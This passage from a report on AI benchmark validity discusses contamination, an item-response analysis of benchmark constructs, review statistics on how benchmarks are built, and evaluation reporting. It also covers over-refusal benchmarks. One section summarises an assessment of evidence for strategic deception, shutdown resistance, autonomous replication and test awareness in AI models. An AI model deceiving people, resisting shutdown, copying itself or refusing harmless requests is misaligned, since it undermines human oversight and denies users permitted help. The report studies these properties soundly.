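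| Does the result carry over? | Partly. Scores fell significantly on a new set of similar problems, probably because of contamination. | Results on word problems alone cannot show this. |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use its results to make claims about logical reasoning. A high score therefore supports the claim that a model can do school mathematics, preferably with a check on new problems. It is weak evidence that the model can reason logically, though other evidence may show that it can.

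Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks for "reasoning" can be told apart from benchmarks for other abilities. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, excluding eight with unsuitable results, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one's developers named. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not.

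The researchers also analysed answers to individual questions with a formula from educational testing:

probability that model m answers question i correctly = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared giving each model one ability with giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured how much the separate abilities improved predictions of answers not used in fitting.

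Pairing a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark improved the AUC by 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 from pairing two reasoning benchmarks. However, the method can detect a real difference between refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it also turns down harmless ones. Pairing one of each improved the AUC by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

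These results show that a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is little evidence of reasoning in particular. They do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Larger and newer models may improve at many things at once, just as older children tend to have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies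 often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for their recent commercial releases.

### How far practice follows

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how researchers build language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts assessed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| What researchers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
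|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence for its construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from easily obtained data. Such data can have hidden limits. For example, when a mathematics exam forbids calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the results may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

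The review is strong evidence that researchers often omit basic checks, but its exact percentages are less certain. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences.

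Reporting of results is poor too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI. They used these, along with interviews, to design a standard record for evaluations, then applied it to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

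Results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group of results, and different test settings may explain many of the differences. Readers often cannot check this because the settings were not reported.

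An October 2026 assessment by Uuk and colleagues applied a validity framework to 19 influential studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI, such as strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. For each property that a study covered, three of the assessment's authors rated the study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and took the majority view. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Mostly doubtful ratings made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the study's result.

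Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, was rated speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster.

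The verdict on situational awareness is the least certain, because stricter ratings would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous ones could have made it "weakly plausible". The studies also covered only models available up to mid-2025, and newer models often recognise when they are being tested, which is one part of situational awareness. Choosing influential studies probably favoured striking positive results, yet no property rated higher than "weakly plausible".

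### Cost, pass marks and rankings

To check validity, Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 graphics processors and a large data collection effort. They have published the results, so the developer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models and compare the rankings with much less work. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist and expect developers to explain any items they skip, but not to satisfy every one. Limited resources do not justify the most basic omissions. For independent questions scored right or wrong, developers can calculate a margin of error from just the score and the number of questions, yet few benchmark papers reported any measure of uncertainty.

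The frameworks rarely specify how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer, though they want stronger evidence when more is at stake. Uuk and colleagues set fixed rules, but nobody can validate those rules without already knowing how plausible loss of control is. A universal threshold would probably be a mistake, because some wrong claims do more harm than others, but a regulator or hospital can still set one for its own decision. Listing the conditions helps people who disagree about the threshold see which condition they disagree about.

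A theory developed for human tests may not fit machines. Examiners rarely need to ask people the same question in several wordings, but small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers. The statistics may not transfer either. Hathcoat points out that a trait that explains differences between people need not describe a process within any one person. Similarly, an "ability" that explains differences among 53 models may not correspond to any mechanism inside one of them. Desai and colleagues also warn that their formula assumes each benchmark measures a single ability. Some useful measures do not, such as the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another.

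Wallach and colleagues reply that AI researchers should borrow the social sciences' process of measurement, not their tests. This defends the general principles well, because asking what a score means and what else could explain it makes as much sense for a thermometer as for an examination. It defends particular statistical models less well, because researchers have to check those models' assumptions again for machines.

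Developers may object that they only need to know which model is better. The stable rankings on ImageNet support this objection, and the results from Desai and colleagues partly support it. If most capability benchmarks rank models similarly, a developer looking for a generally stronger model can use almost any of them, regardless of what the benchmark is called.

The same argument fails for safety. Models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at accepting harmless ones, so the choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking. Benchmarks that developers described as measuring the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Benchmarks can also agree because they share methods. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than sharing a concept.

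Some decisions depend on how capable or risky a model is, rather than on how it ranks against other models. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, a category whose developers have more obligations. A regulator cannot make that decision from a ranking, because all of the ranked models may be dangerous, or none of them.
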